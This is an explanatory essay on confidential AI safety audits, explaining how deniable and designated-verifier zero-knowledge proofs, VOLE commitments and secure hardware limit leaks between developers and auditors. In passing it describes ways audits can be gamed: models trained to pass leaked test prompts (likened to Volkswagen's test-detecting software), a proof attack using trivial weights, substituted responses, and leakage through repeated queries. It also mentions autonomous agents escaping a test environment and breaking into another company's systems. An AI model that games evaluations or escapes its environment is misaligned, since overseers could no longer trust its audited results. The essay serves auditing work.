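# Checking an AI model's safety in confidence, without evidence that others can copy or reuse

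## What an auditor checks, and what can leak

In an AI safety audit, someone outside a company checks a claim the company makes about its AI model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such audits to be based on deep, secure access to unpublished information, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, says outside assessments may help confirm safety claims and add independence.

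A developer (the party that owns the model) does not want to hand over a model that was expensive to build, and an auditor (the party that checks it) does not want to show its test questions to the company it is testing. Both may also worry about outsiders who might obtain the evidence, such as a competitor, a plaintiff's lawyer or someone looking for a way around the model's safeguards. Cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and physical inspection all reduce what is revealed when an auditor checks a claim, but each still exposes something.

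### One claim and a thousand prompts

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to at most 2% of dangerous requests. This is a safety property, meaning a claim about a model that someone can check. An auditor writes 1,000 dangerous requests, keeps them secret, sends them to the model and grades the answers by the auditor's own rules. It counts 12 harmful answers, a rate of 1.2%.

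A model whose true rate was exactly 2% would give 20 harmful answers on average, but it would give 12 or fewer by luck in about 4% of such tests. So the count supports the claim fairly well, provided that the prompts are a fair sample of dangerous requests, the answers came from the model in question, and the prompts were new to the model.

That last condition is fragile. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose the true rate is 3%, which breaks the claim, but 600 of the prompts are in the training data and the model has learned to refuse exactly those. The other 400 would yield about 12 harmful answers, and the auditor would report the same 1.2%. This can happen by accident, but a developer that could read the test might also deliberately train its model to behave safely on those tasks and nowhere else. *Flexible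 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this risk as a reason to keep the test's content secret.

### What each side has to protect

The developer's most valuable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, write that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and point to a growing number of statements that treat securing weights as a national security issue.

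The developer also guards its inference code, the software that runs the weights on a prompt and returns an answer. The code can show how the model is built and how it generates its output, which competitors could copy. Details of the safeguards are also sensitive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor who is allowed to retrain the model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them. It adds that an auditor with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

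The first thing an auditor needs to protect is its prompts. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) treat prompts as intellectual property that could let auditors operate as private businesses. They also treat secrecy as a way to keep companies from training their models on the audit. Some prompts are dangerous in themselves, since a good test question about a weapon may contain part of the answer.

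The grading rules also need protection, even if no prompt leaks. If the auditor's rules counted an answer as harmful only when it gave exact quantities, a developer that knew this could train the model to leave out the quantities and supply everything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official test from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

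Some of the 12 harmful answers may contain working instructions, which neither side wants in circulation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* takes maximum transparency as its default but, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, makes exceptions for weapons and cyber datasets and for insights into how to break a model's safeguards.

The parties may also disagree about who should see the result itself, 12 out of 1,000. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which they choose whether one or both of them receive it. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summarized or redacted version to everyone else. It matters a good deal who does the redacting. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems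 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

### Secrecy, proof and reuse

"Protecting" these assets can mean several things. Suppose a thief copies a file from the auditor's laptop that holds the 1,000 prompts, the answers and the grades. Secrecy has failed, but how much harm follows depends on two further questions.

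One question is whether the stolen file would prove anything to outsiders. If the developer's server digitally signed every answer, the thief can show that this model wrote these 12 harmful texts. The file is then transferable evidence, meaning a record that would convince an outsider who took no part in the audit. If the answers are unsigned, the file is non-transferable evidence. The auditor was convinced because it watched the answers arrive from a model it had reason to think was the right one. An outsider has only the thief's word, since the auditor could have typed the answers itself. A closely related property is deniability, which means that the record of an exchange does not prove to outsiders that the exchange took place at all.

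Deniability does not stop a thief from using what is in the file. A thief can train a model on unsigned prompts as well as on signed ones, and a working recipe for a toxin works even if nobody can prove where it came from. The auditor can use each prompt only once, so that a stolen copy is no help in the next audit, but there is no way to make a stolen recipe or an unencrypted copy of the weights useless.

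An audit can succeed at one of these goals and fail at the others. Suppose a sealed computer hides the prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor, then issues a signed certificate reading "12 of 1,000". The prompts and weights stay secret, but the certificate convinces everyone. An unsigned transcript on an open web page reveals every prompt, though it convinces nobody.

### Who wants evidence that convinces nobody else

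For a developer, the most concrete worry is probably a lawsuit. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write as lawyers about red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Red teaming done properly produces many records. An opponent in court may search them for evidence that the developer knew of a flaw, especially if the developer cannot show that it then acted on it. In the running case, the records document 12 failures. In US law, attorney-client privilege may shield such records, but a developer can lose the privilege by showing them to a third party, including a regulator, and even a summary may put the underlying findings at risk. A record that proves nothing to outsiders could therefore help the developer, but only partly, because opposing counsel can still question employees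 about the facts, as Eichen and colleagues note.

A rival could use a signed list of a competitor's failures to win customers, who would have little reason to trust an unsigned list. Leaving a list unsigned gives only limited protection against attackers. A signed list of prompts that got through the safeguards would save an attacker some effort, but anyone with access to the live model can try the prompts on an unsigned list and see which ones work.

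A developer will want some of its evidence to be convincing. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies use outside results to show governments and customers that their models are safe enough to release. The developer in the example would be happy for everyone to believe the 1.2% figure but would prefer that nobody could authenticate the 12 transcripts. The public, which bears the risk, has its own claim to the evidence and may not accept that division.

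The auditor wants confidentiality to protect its test set. To convince outsiders by ordinary means, it would have to publish the prompts, answers and grading rules so that others could repeat the work, and it could not use the test again. Even a partial leak does more damage if it comes with proof that the questions are real, because a buyer then knows they are worth training on. If the auditor could have made the file up, the buyer might be paying for decoys. This protection is modest, since plausible test questions are useful training material anyway.

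### Show the prompts or hand over the weights

The auditor usually sends its prompts through the developer's API, an interface much like the one paying customers use, so the developer receives all 1,000 prompts in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log anything may limit what the developer does with them, but the auditor has to trust the developer to comply. Trask and colleagues point out that prompts could also accidentally end up in a later training run. They cite an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

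Alternatively, the developer can hand over the weights so that the auditor can run the test on its own machines. This is easy for models with public weights but rarely happens for the leading proprietary models. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same trade-off from inside Google, which worked with several partners that year to pilot double-blind evaluations as a way around it. In these evaluations, the developer does not see the prompts and the auditor does not see the weights.

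The API also carries risks for the developer. Goyal and colleagues list attacks that use only API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation of it. Richer access reveals more. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (prompts in, answers out), grey-box access (some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain the model). The next-word probabilities alone may be enough for an auditor to work out parts of the architecture.

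An auditor can count harmful answers with only black-box access. The auditor in the example would want the weights only so that it could run the model itself, which hides the prompts from the developer and confirms which model is answering. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent, and found that access to the model's internals was decisive for catching it. They used 1,500 small classifiers, so the finding is weak evidence of how much access an auditor of a large commercial chatbot would need. But it does show that an auditor that sees only answers can have trouble telling whether they are the model's responses to the inputs it sent.

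### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation of proprietary models cannot work well unless both sides' secrets are safe, and that existing methods protect the model owner's secrets but do not adequately protect the evaluator's. In their notation, $P_M$ is the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem if both are.

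Members of $P_M \cap R_E$ are easy to find. For example, the auditor needs to know exactly which version of the model it tested, but the developer may prefer to stay vague, because a cautious version scores better and a more permissive one may sell better. The other intersection is less obvious, since the developer has no direct need to read the prompts. But the developer does need assurance that the auditor stays within the agreed bounds and handles secrets carefully, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the prompts.

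API testing favours the developer in this conflict. Some developers offer a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators get it or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, responded by keeping a separate "semi-private" set of questions for commercial APIs, and tested OpenAI's o3 model only on that set. Developers also have more bargaining power, because these audits are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the auditor's terms can walk away. A badly drafted legal mandate could reverse this imbalance and put the weights at risk.

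Most of the research proposals that the paper reviews don't hide the audit from the developer. One requires the developer to read and approve all the audit code. Two others, based on zero-knowledge proofs, assume that the developer sees the whole audit. An early trial with secure hardware hid the test data from the developer, but it revealed the model's architecture to the auditor.

Some people think audits should be open to public view so that others can judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors without exposing their tests, and that openness could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. Another objection to keeping methods confidential is that a developer who can see them can help. Anthropic said after an early outside audit of one of its models that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their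 approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more access and information, and accept that the auditors will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

That reply seems right for the 2% claim, where the prompts already exist and the developer's advice would add little. It is weaker for open-ended searches for unknown faults, where knowing the model helps a lot. The paper also doesn't measure how often auditors' prompts leak through APIs, so its case rests on incentives and the lack of any way to check for leaks.

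### The basic tools

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the integrity of evaluation data, the verification of model properties and verifiable audits among its unsolved problems. Most attempts to solve them use the same few tools.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts what it runs, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer could load its model's weights into an enclave and the auditor could load its prompts, without either seeing the other's data. Trask and colleagues state that this requires users to trust the company operating the machine and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them.

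Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software an enclave is running. Both parties can check it before sending the enclave anything secret.

A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so nobody can change the data later without detection. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights before the audit, and an auditor could do the same for its prompts and grading rules.

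A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could in principle use one to show that the committed weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Anyone can check a publicly verifiable proof, such as a zk-SNARK, at any later time, so it is transferable evidence. A designated-verifier proof convinces only one named verifier, because others know that verifier could have forged it.

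## Theory: how a proof can convince only one party

Suppose the developer wants to prove to the auditor that its committed weights produced the 1,000 graded answers, but doesn't want the proof to convince anyone who steals the auditor's files. A sound argument normally stays sound when someone forwards it, so cryptographers make the proof depend on something only the auditor can know, such as the order in which messages arrived or the fact that nobody else holds the auditor's secret key.

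*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which studies cryptographic certificates for models, gives the standard definitions. The prover (here the developer) and the verifier (the auditor) both know a statement. The prover also holds a witness, the private data that makes the statement true, such as the weights. A proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a valid witness always succeeds. It must also have knowledge soundness, meaning that any prover the verifier accepts has a valid witness. Zero knowledge means that the transcript of an honest exchange reveals only that a witness exists.

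A single secret number can stand in for the weights while the mechanism is unfamiliar.

### A transcript the auditor could have written

This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 run through 11 different values and then repeat, because $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 1, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The developer's secret is 3 and its public value is $2^3 = 8$. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 3 by trial. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or comparable structures, for which nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent.

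The developer wants to show that it knows the secret behind 8. Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers (1994), in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols*, use a three-message protocol by Schnorr as their example of such a proof:

1. The developer picks a random number, say 6, and sends $2^6 = 18$.
2. The auditor picks a random challenge, say 5, and sends it.
3. The developer responds with $6 + 5 \cdot 3 = 21$, which is 10 modulo 11. The auditor checks that $2^{10}$ equals $18 \cdot 8^5$. Both are 12.

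The auditor has good reason to be convinced, because a developer who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge. Suppose that after sending 18, the developer could answer the challenge 5 with 10 and the challenge 9 with 0. Dividing the difference of the responses by the difference of the challenges, $(10 - 0)/(5 - 9)$ modulo 11, gives the secret, 3. So anyone able to answer both challenges could work out the secret. A developer who doesn't know it can pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, with a chance of 1 in 11 here and a negligible chance with numbers of realistic size.

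The auditor keeps a file containing the transcript 18, 5, 10, but it could have made this file alone by working backwards. It would pick the challenge 5 and the response 10 first, then compute the first message that passes the check, which is $2^{10}$ divided by $8^5$, or 18. This calculation doesn't use the secret 3. If the auditor picks the challenge and the response at random, its invented transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

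Cryptographers call this backwards recipe a simulator. The transcript doesn't give away the secret, because whatever the auditor can compute from a real transcript, it could have computed from one it made up. The transcript also convinces nobody else, because the auditor could have made it up. The auditor knows that it received 18 before it chose 5, but a stranger reading the file can't check that order.

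The argument assumes that the auditor picks the challenge at random, so Cramer and colleagues call the property honest-verifier zero-knowledge. They do not claim that the protocol stays zero-knowledge against a verifier who cheats.

### When a hash picks the challenge

A live exchange is inconvenient because the developer has to be online and repeat it for every new auditor. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the auditor's random challenge with the output of a hash function, a public function that turns any input into a short, unpredictable-looking value. In the notation of *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019), the challenge becomes $c = H(x, a)$, where $x$ is the statement and $a$ is the developer's first message. The developer can then compute the challenge alone and send the whole proof at once.

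Suppose the hash of 8 and 18 is 9. The developer computes the response $6 + 9 \cdot 3 = 33$, which is 0 modulo 11, and publishes the pair 18 and 0. Anyone can recompute the 9 and check that $2^0$ equals $18 \cdot 8^9$ (both are 1).

Working backwards now fails. A forger who starts from the challenge 5 and the response 1 gets 3 as the first message. That is useless unless the hash of 8 and 3 happens to be 5, and the forger can't choose what the hash returns. With only 11 possible challenges, the forger would soon find a match by luck, but with $2^{128}$ there is no realistic chance of one. The file therefore shows that whoever made the proof settled on 18 before learning the challenge, because the challenge depends on the 18. This gives a stranger the same grounds for belief as the auditor.

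People often want a proof that anyone can check. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the hash step as standard in zero-knowledge systems for checking a language model's answers. Public checking is a design goal of *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In its scheme, the developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights, together with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. A user then supplies an audit function $F$, and the developer proves that it ran $F$ honestly on the hidden data and weights. Anyone can check the proof afterwards.

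Such a proof would keep the developer's weights secret but leave permanent evidence that its model gave 12 harmful answers. The proof is still technically zero-knowledge, but that guarantee is weaker than it looks. Cryptographers model the hash as a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a fresh random value for every new input, and they let the simulator choose those values. The simulator can therefore work backwards to 18 as before and then set the hash of 8 and 18 to 5, which no real auditor can do with a published hash function.

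### What Pass proved about deniability

Pass (2003) turned this observation into a definition in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*. A protocol is deniable if it is zero-knowledge and the verifier can run the simulator itself. Without a public hash or other shared set-up, every zero-knowledge protocol meets the second condition, but with shared set-up a protocol can be zero-knowledge without being deniable.

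Pass studied two kinds of set-up: the random oracle and the common reference string, a random string that every party can read and none of them chose. In the ordinary definition, the simulator invents the string and may build a hidden shortcut into it, but an auditor has to use the same string as everyone else. The problem is clearest with one-message proofs, which exist in both settings. Someone who receives such a proof can forward it to a third person and convince them of something the recipient couldn't have proved before.

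Pass's stricter definition requires the simulator to use the public string as it stands. Under this definition, the results for reference strings are almost all negative. If a deniable proof in this setting has only one or three messages, the claim belongs to BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices. The auditor could therefore have checked the claim without the developer. The same is true for protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which the auditor sends only random values (given a standard assumption about commitments), and for fixed-round protocols that must stay deniable while many sessions run at once.

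A further theorem shows that a reference string can't make deniable proofs much more efficient than they are without one. In any deniable protocol that uses such a string, the two parties can generate it themselves. The developer commits to a random string, the auditor replies with another, the developer opens its commitment, and they combine the two strings. The result is a zero-knowledge protocol with no public string, which adds about twice the string's length plus one commitment to what the parties send.

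These theorems concern simulators that run the verifier as a black box, without examining its code. Pass leaves open whether other simulators could do better. The theorems do not contradict the three-message proof above, because its simulation covers only an auditor who chooses the challenge honestly.

The random oracle gives a more useful result. One message is still too few, but two are enough, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Pass's protocol works like this:

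1. The auditor picks a fresh secret number, applies a one-way function to it and sends the output, along with a proof that it knows the secret.
2. The developer replies with a proof that *either* its claim is true *or* it knows the auditor's secret. The proof doesn't reveal which.

The reply convinces the auditor because the developer had no way to learn the secret from the first message. It wouldn't convince anyone else, because the auditor knows the secret and could have written the reply itself. The first message includes a proof that the auditor knows the secret. Without that proof, an auditor might somehow produce the output without knowing the secret behind it. That auditor couldn't have forged the reply, so its record of the exchange could convince others.

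Pass's simulator can see the inputs that the auditor feeds to the hash function, though it can no longer choose the outputs, and it reads the secret from those inputs. The general construction repeats a small proof many times, which adds communication, and Pass offers a four-round variant that needs less. The random oracle is also an idealisation. Pass cites a result by Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi that some schemes are secure with an ideal oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Those schemes were built as counterexamples, but they mean that a proof in this model gives strong evidence that a real system is secure and does not guarantee it.

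### "The claim is true, or I know your key"

The either-or trick is older than Pass's theorems. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) proposed it with a long-term key in place of the fresh secret. One motivating case was a software vendor that signs its products to show they are free of viruses and wants only paying customers to be able to check the signatures. An earlier kind of signature required the vendor's cooperation for every check, but several people could secretly take part in one session and all be convinced. Another case was voting, where a voter should be able to confirm that the centre counted their vote without getting evidence that would show a coercer how they voted.

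Their solution is for Alice to prove to Bob that either the claim is true or she is Bob. Bob knows that he didn't write the proof, so he accepts the claim. The proof won't convince anyone he forwards it to, because Bob could have written it himself by proving that he is Bob.

Two years earlier, Cramer and colleagues had published a convenient way to prove that one of two statements is true. The developer answers two Schnorr proofs at once, and the auditor's single challenge fixes only the sum of the two proofs' challenges. The developer can therefore choose one of them in advance and fake the proof that goes with it. It cannot then control the other challenge, so it has to answer that one honestly.

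Keep the developer's secret 3 and public value 8, and give the auditor the secret 7 and the public value $2^7 = 13$. The developer can't compute 7 from 13 (at realistic sizes), so it fakes the auditor's half and gives a real proof for its own. The first messages are 18 for the developer's half and 12 for the auditor's. The auditor sends the challenge 9. It splits into 5 and 4, and the responses are 10 and 5. The auditor makes three checks:

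- $5 + 4 = 9$, so the split is valid.
- $2^{10} = 18 \cdot 8^5 = 12$, so the developer's half holds.
- $2^5 = 12 \cdot 13^4 = 9$, so the auditor's half holds.

Both halves pass, and no one can tell from the numbers which one was fake. The auditor can produce the same transcript using the secret 7, without using the 3.

| Step | Developer, who knows 3 | Auditor, who knows 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a challenge and response for the other party's half | 4 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
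| Works backwards to that half's first message | $2^5 / 13^4 = 12$ | $2^{10} / 8^5 = 18$ |
| Picks a random number for its own half and computes the first message | 6, so $2^6 = 18$ | 10, so $2^{10} = 12$ |
| Learns the overall challenge 9 and subtracts | $9 - 4 = 5$ | $9 - 5 = 4$ |
| Answers its own half with its secret | $6 + 5 \cdot 3 = 21$, or 10 | $10 + 4 \cdot 7 = 38$, or 5 |

This small system has $11^4 = 14{,}641$ valid transcripts, and each party's method produces every one of them with equal probability. An outsider with unlimited computing power could recover both secrets and still couldn't tell who had written the file. If the auditor reveals its secret, 7, to show good faith, that only confirms that the auditor could have forged the proof.

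In the table, neither party needs to know the overall challenge until it has fixed both first messages, so the challenge can come from a hash of 18 and 12. Using a hash makes the simple Schnorr proof convincing to everyone, because the auditor can no longer fake it by working backwards. Here the auditor can still fake a proof, because it works backwards on only one half and completes the other half forwards with its key, whatever the hash returns. The developer can therefore send a single message that convinces only the auditor. This is compatible with Pass's result that one message is too few for a deniable proof, because that result is for a random-oracle setting with no published auditor's key. Pass points to designated verifiers as a way to get deniable proofs once such keys exist.

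Jakobsson and colleagues built their own version from a trap-door commitment, which binds everyone except the holder of a particular key. To commit to a number $w$, the developer picks a random $r$ and computes $2^w \cdot 13^r$ modulo 23. With $w = 2$ and $r = 3$, the commitment is $4 \cdot 12 = 48$, which is 2 modulo 23. The developer can't find another way to open it. The auditor holds the key, 7, and knows that $2^7$ is 13 modulo 23, so the auditor can also open the commitment as $w = 9$ with $r = 2$, because $6 \cdot 8$ is also 48.

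In the one-message version, the developer commits to $w$, hashes the commitment together with its first messages to get a value $h$, and answers the challenge $h + w$. The developer must fix $w$ before it sees $h$, so it can't control the sum. The auditor can choose the sum first, work backwards from it to a fake proof, compute $h$, and then reopen the commitment to the $w$ that makes $h + w$ equal the chosen sum.

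The scheme extends to several verifiers. If a regulator with the secret 2 and the public value 4 joins the auditor, their joint public value is $13 \cdot 4 = 52$, which reduces to 6, and the matching secret is $7 + 2 = 9$, which neither knows alone. Each accepts the proof because it knows that it didn't help forge it. Outsiders can't rule out that the two forged it together, which they could do without revealing their secrets to each other.

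The claim in the either-or construction need not be about a secret exponent. Cramer and colleagues show that the construction works for any claim with a three-message proof in which the verifier sends only random values, answers to two different challenges reveal the witness, and an honest exchange can be simulated. In principle, the developer's half could therefore be a statement about committed weights, while the auditor's half stays as small as it is here.

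The method depends on several assumptions. The auditor must be sure that the developer hasn't stolen or computed its key. Otherwise the developer could use the key to prove the second half without proving the claim. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore note that their method is strictly an argument, not a proof, since a prover with enough computing power could break the key. The auditor must also know its own key, because if it could show an outsider that it didn't, the outsider would conclude that the claim was true. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that verifiers prove they know their keys when they register them, in a setting where they can't get outside help. The one-message version also requires a secure hash function.

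The most awkward assumption for an auditing firm is that outsiders believe it *might* forge a transcript, because its reputation depends on their believing it never would. If a thief publishes a designated-verifier proof stolen from such a firm, outsiders know the thief couldn't have forged it without the firm's key. If they also trust the firm not to have forged it, they can conclude that it came from the developer. Jakobsson and colleagues address this with a stronger definition, under which the prover also encrypts the transcript to the verifier. An honest verifier won't decrypt it for anyone else, and an outsider can't tell the encrypted version from random noise. This protects a stolen file as long as the thief gets neither the key nor a decrypted copy. It can't stop a trusted firm from telling people what it saw, but as Jakobsson and colleagues point out, someone who trusts the verifier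 that much could take its word without any proof.

### Proofs that depend on the auditor's secret number

Another family of proofs has a designated verifier for a practical reason. Its designers wanted fast proofs about large computations, and found that they could get them if the auditor kept a secret. These proofs use vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a protocol that deals matching numbers to two parties without showing either party the other's share. For each value $x$ in the computation, the developer holds $x$ and a tag $M$. The auditor holds a key $K$ and a number $\Delta$ that it uses throughout, and they satisfy

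$$K = M + \Delta x.$$

*Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications* (Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky, 2020) describes the idea geometrically. The developer holds a line, and the auditor learns its height at a single random point. In the equation, $x$ is the slope, $M$ is the height at zero and $K$ is the height at $\Delta$. One point doesn't reveal the line's slope or its height at zero.

With $\Delta = 37$, $x = 5$ and $M = 20$, the auditor's key is $K = 20 + 37 \cdot 5 = 205$, which is 3 modulo 101. If the developer later reveals $x$ and $M$, the auditor can check that they fit this key. To claim that the original value was $x = 6$, the developer would need a tag that gives the same key, and the only one is $3 - 37 \cdot 6$, which is 84 modulo 101. Finding that tag amounts to finding $\Delta$, since the new tag is the old one minus 37. The developer doesn't know $\Delta$, so it can only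 guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Real systems use far larger numbers, and with about $2^{64}$ possible values of $\Delta$, a guess has almost no chance of succeeding.

The auditor knows $\Delta$, so it can write down $x = 6$ and $M = 84$ as easily as $x = 5$ and $M = 20$, and it can find a matching $M$ for any other $x$. An outsider who receives the whole file, including the key, sees that the equation balances but learns nothing about what the developer committed to.

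VOLE gives the developer random values, so the developer needs a way to commit to a value of its choice. Suppose the protocol gave it the random value 60 with the tag 20, so the auditor's key is 18. To turn the 60 into a 5, the developer sends the difference, $5 - 60$, or 46 modulo 101. The auditor adds $37 \cdot 46$ to its key and gets 3, as before. The auditor learns nothing about the 5 from the 46, because it doesn't know the 60.

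Addition then needs no communication, because each party adds the numbers it already has. If the developer has a second value $y = 4$ with the tag 10, the auditor's key for it is 57. The developer adds the values to get 9 and the tags to get 30, and the auditor adds the keys to get 60. The results are consistent, since $30 + 37 \cdot 9$ is 60 modulo 101.

Multiplication takes a little algebra. Suppose the developer also commits to $z = 20$ with the tag 7, so that the key is 40, and wants to prove that $z = xy$. Substituting the basic equation for each key gives

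$$K_x K_y - \Delta K_z = M_x M_y + (x M_y + y M_x - M_z)\,\Delta + (xy - z)\,\Delta^2.$$

If the product is right, the last term is zero and the rest is linear in $\Delta$. The developer knows both coefficients, here 99 and 22, and sends them to the auditor, who compares $99 + 22 \cdot 37$ with $3 \cdot 57 - 37 \cdot 40$. Both equal 4 modulo 101. If the developer had committed to a wrong product, the $\Delta^2$ term would remain, and the product would pass the check for at most 2 of the 101 possible values of $\Delta$, because a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. In practice, the developer masks the two coefficients with a spare random entry so that they reveal nothing, and the parties check many products together.

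Running a neural network is mostly addition and multiplication, so the same checks can in principle cover a model's answer to a prompt. A large model needs billions of these operations, so the main practical question is how much computation the checks require.

This security requires that the developer not learn $\Delta$ before it finishes proving, and that the protocol that deals out the numbers be secure. The most efficient versions of that protocol assume that learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that nobody can quickly solve a large system of linear equations in which a few of the answers are wrong. The auditor must also choose $\Delta$ alone and keep it private, since an outsider who helped choose it might be convinced too.

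In *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*, Baum, Braun and colleagues (2023) say the main disadvantage of earlier VOLE proofs is that they are inherently designated-verifier, because the verifier has to keep a secret state. In their version, the developer first commits to the messages it would have sent while dealing out the numbers. The auditor announces its choice of $\Delta$ only after the developer has finished the proof, and the developer then opens just the commitments that the auditor needs for its keys. The developer still can't cheat, because it committed to everything before it learned $\Delta$. Since the auditor sends only random values, a hash can replace it, and anyone can check the result. For large fields, Baum and colleagues report that this version communicates two or three field elements per multiplication, depending on the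 security level, compared with one for the designated-verifier version.

A developer could therefore use much the same algebra to produce a proof that convinces only one auditor or one that convinces anyone, with a moderate difference in overhead. An audit contract that specifies only "a VOLE-based zero-knowledge proof" does not determine whether the auditor could use the resulting file to convince others.

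### The claim inside the proof

Theorems about these protocols all have the same form: if the verifier accepts, the statement is true, except with some tiny probability. Cryptography cannot establish whether that statement is the safety property the auditor cares about.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* describes the usual statement as the model's architecture, the prompt, the answer and a commitment to the weights. A valid proof shows that running this architecture with the committed weights on this prompt gives this answer. It doesn't show that customers get the same weights, or even that the weights belong to a serious model. The attack in the paper's title uses weights that make the computation trivial. The proof also doesn't cover a safety filter in front of the model unless the designers include it. The proof hides only the weights. Both parties can see the statement, so the developer sees the prompt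 and the auditor sees the architecture.

For the claim of at most 2% harmful answers, a proof could show that the committed weights produced all 1,000 answers. The auditor would still have to grade them, or the parties would have to agree on a grading program and include it in the proof. A valid proof also wouldn't rule out contamination. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* sets a more demanding goal, that a model that passes certification must actually have the audited property even when the company behind it is trying to cheat. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs establish a property only on a given test set, so meeting that goal depends on how the test set is chosen.

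If the developer commits to its weights before it sees the prompts, it can't deliberately retrain the model to suit them. This doesn't prevent accidental contamination, because the prompts may have reached the training data long before the commitment. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes a design that could partly address this. Its audit function runs on the training data as well as the weights, so an auditor could supply a function that searches the data for the prompts. But the developer has to run the function, so it would learn the prompts.

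## Theory: what secrecy and non-transferability cannot do

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, but the statement itself can reveal information. If it is "this model gave 12 harmful answers to the auditor's 1,000 prompts", anyone who reads it learns something about both the model and the test. Cryptography can't remove this leak, because the parties ran the audit to get that number.

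### How many bits a result carries

A result can carry at most log₂(N) bits, where N is the number of possible outcomes. It usually carries less, because some outcomes are more likely than others. The last column assumes that the reader already expects a harmful-answer rate of about 1.2% and that the results for different prompts are independent.

| What the audit releases | Possible outcomes | Upper limit | For a reader who expects 1.2% |
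|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 12 | 2 | 1 bit | about 1 bit |
| A score out of 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10 bits | about 4 bits |
| A result for each prompt | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 bits | about 94 bits |

The text of the answers would add far more, since one paragraph of English carries several hundred bits. The counts also don't measure harm. An attacker may gain more from the one bit showing that a particular request gets past the safeguards than from the whole score.

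### Repeated tests

Suppose a sealed computer runs the secret model on the secret prompts and releases only the number of harmful answers. The auditor submits all 1,000 prompts and gets 12, then submits all but one and gets 11. If the model answers the same way every time, the auditor now knows that the missing prompt drew a harmful answer, although the developer agreed to release only totals. By leaving out each prompt in turn, the auditor can identify all 12 prompts that drew harmful answers.

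An auditor that chooses each question based on the last answer needs far fewer questions, even if the machine replies only yes or no. It asks whether the first 500 prompts contain a failure, then keeps halving whichever group contains one. It can find one failure with ten questions and all 12 with about 120. There are about $2^{91}$ ways to pick 12 prompts out of 1,000, so no strategy can guarantee finding all 12 with fewer than 91 yes-or-no questions.

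The developer can also learn about a test it can't see by submitting altered models to it. Suppose the developer makes the model refuse every question about chemistry, and the number of harmful answers drops from 30 to 18. The developer then knows that 12 of the failures came from chemistry prompts, and can focus its next round of training on chemistry.

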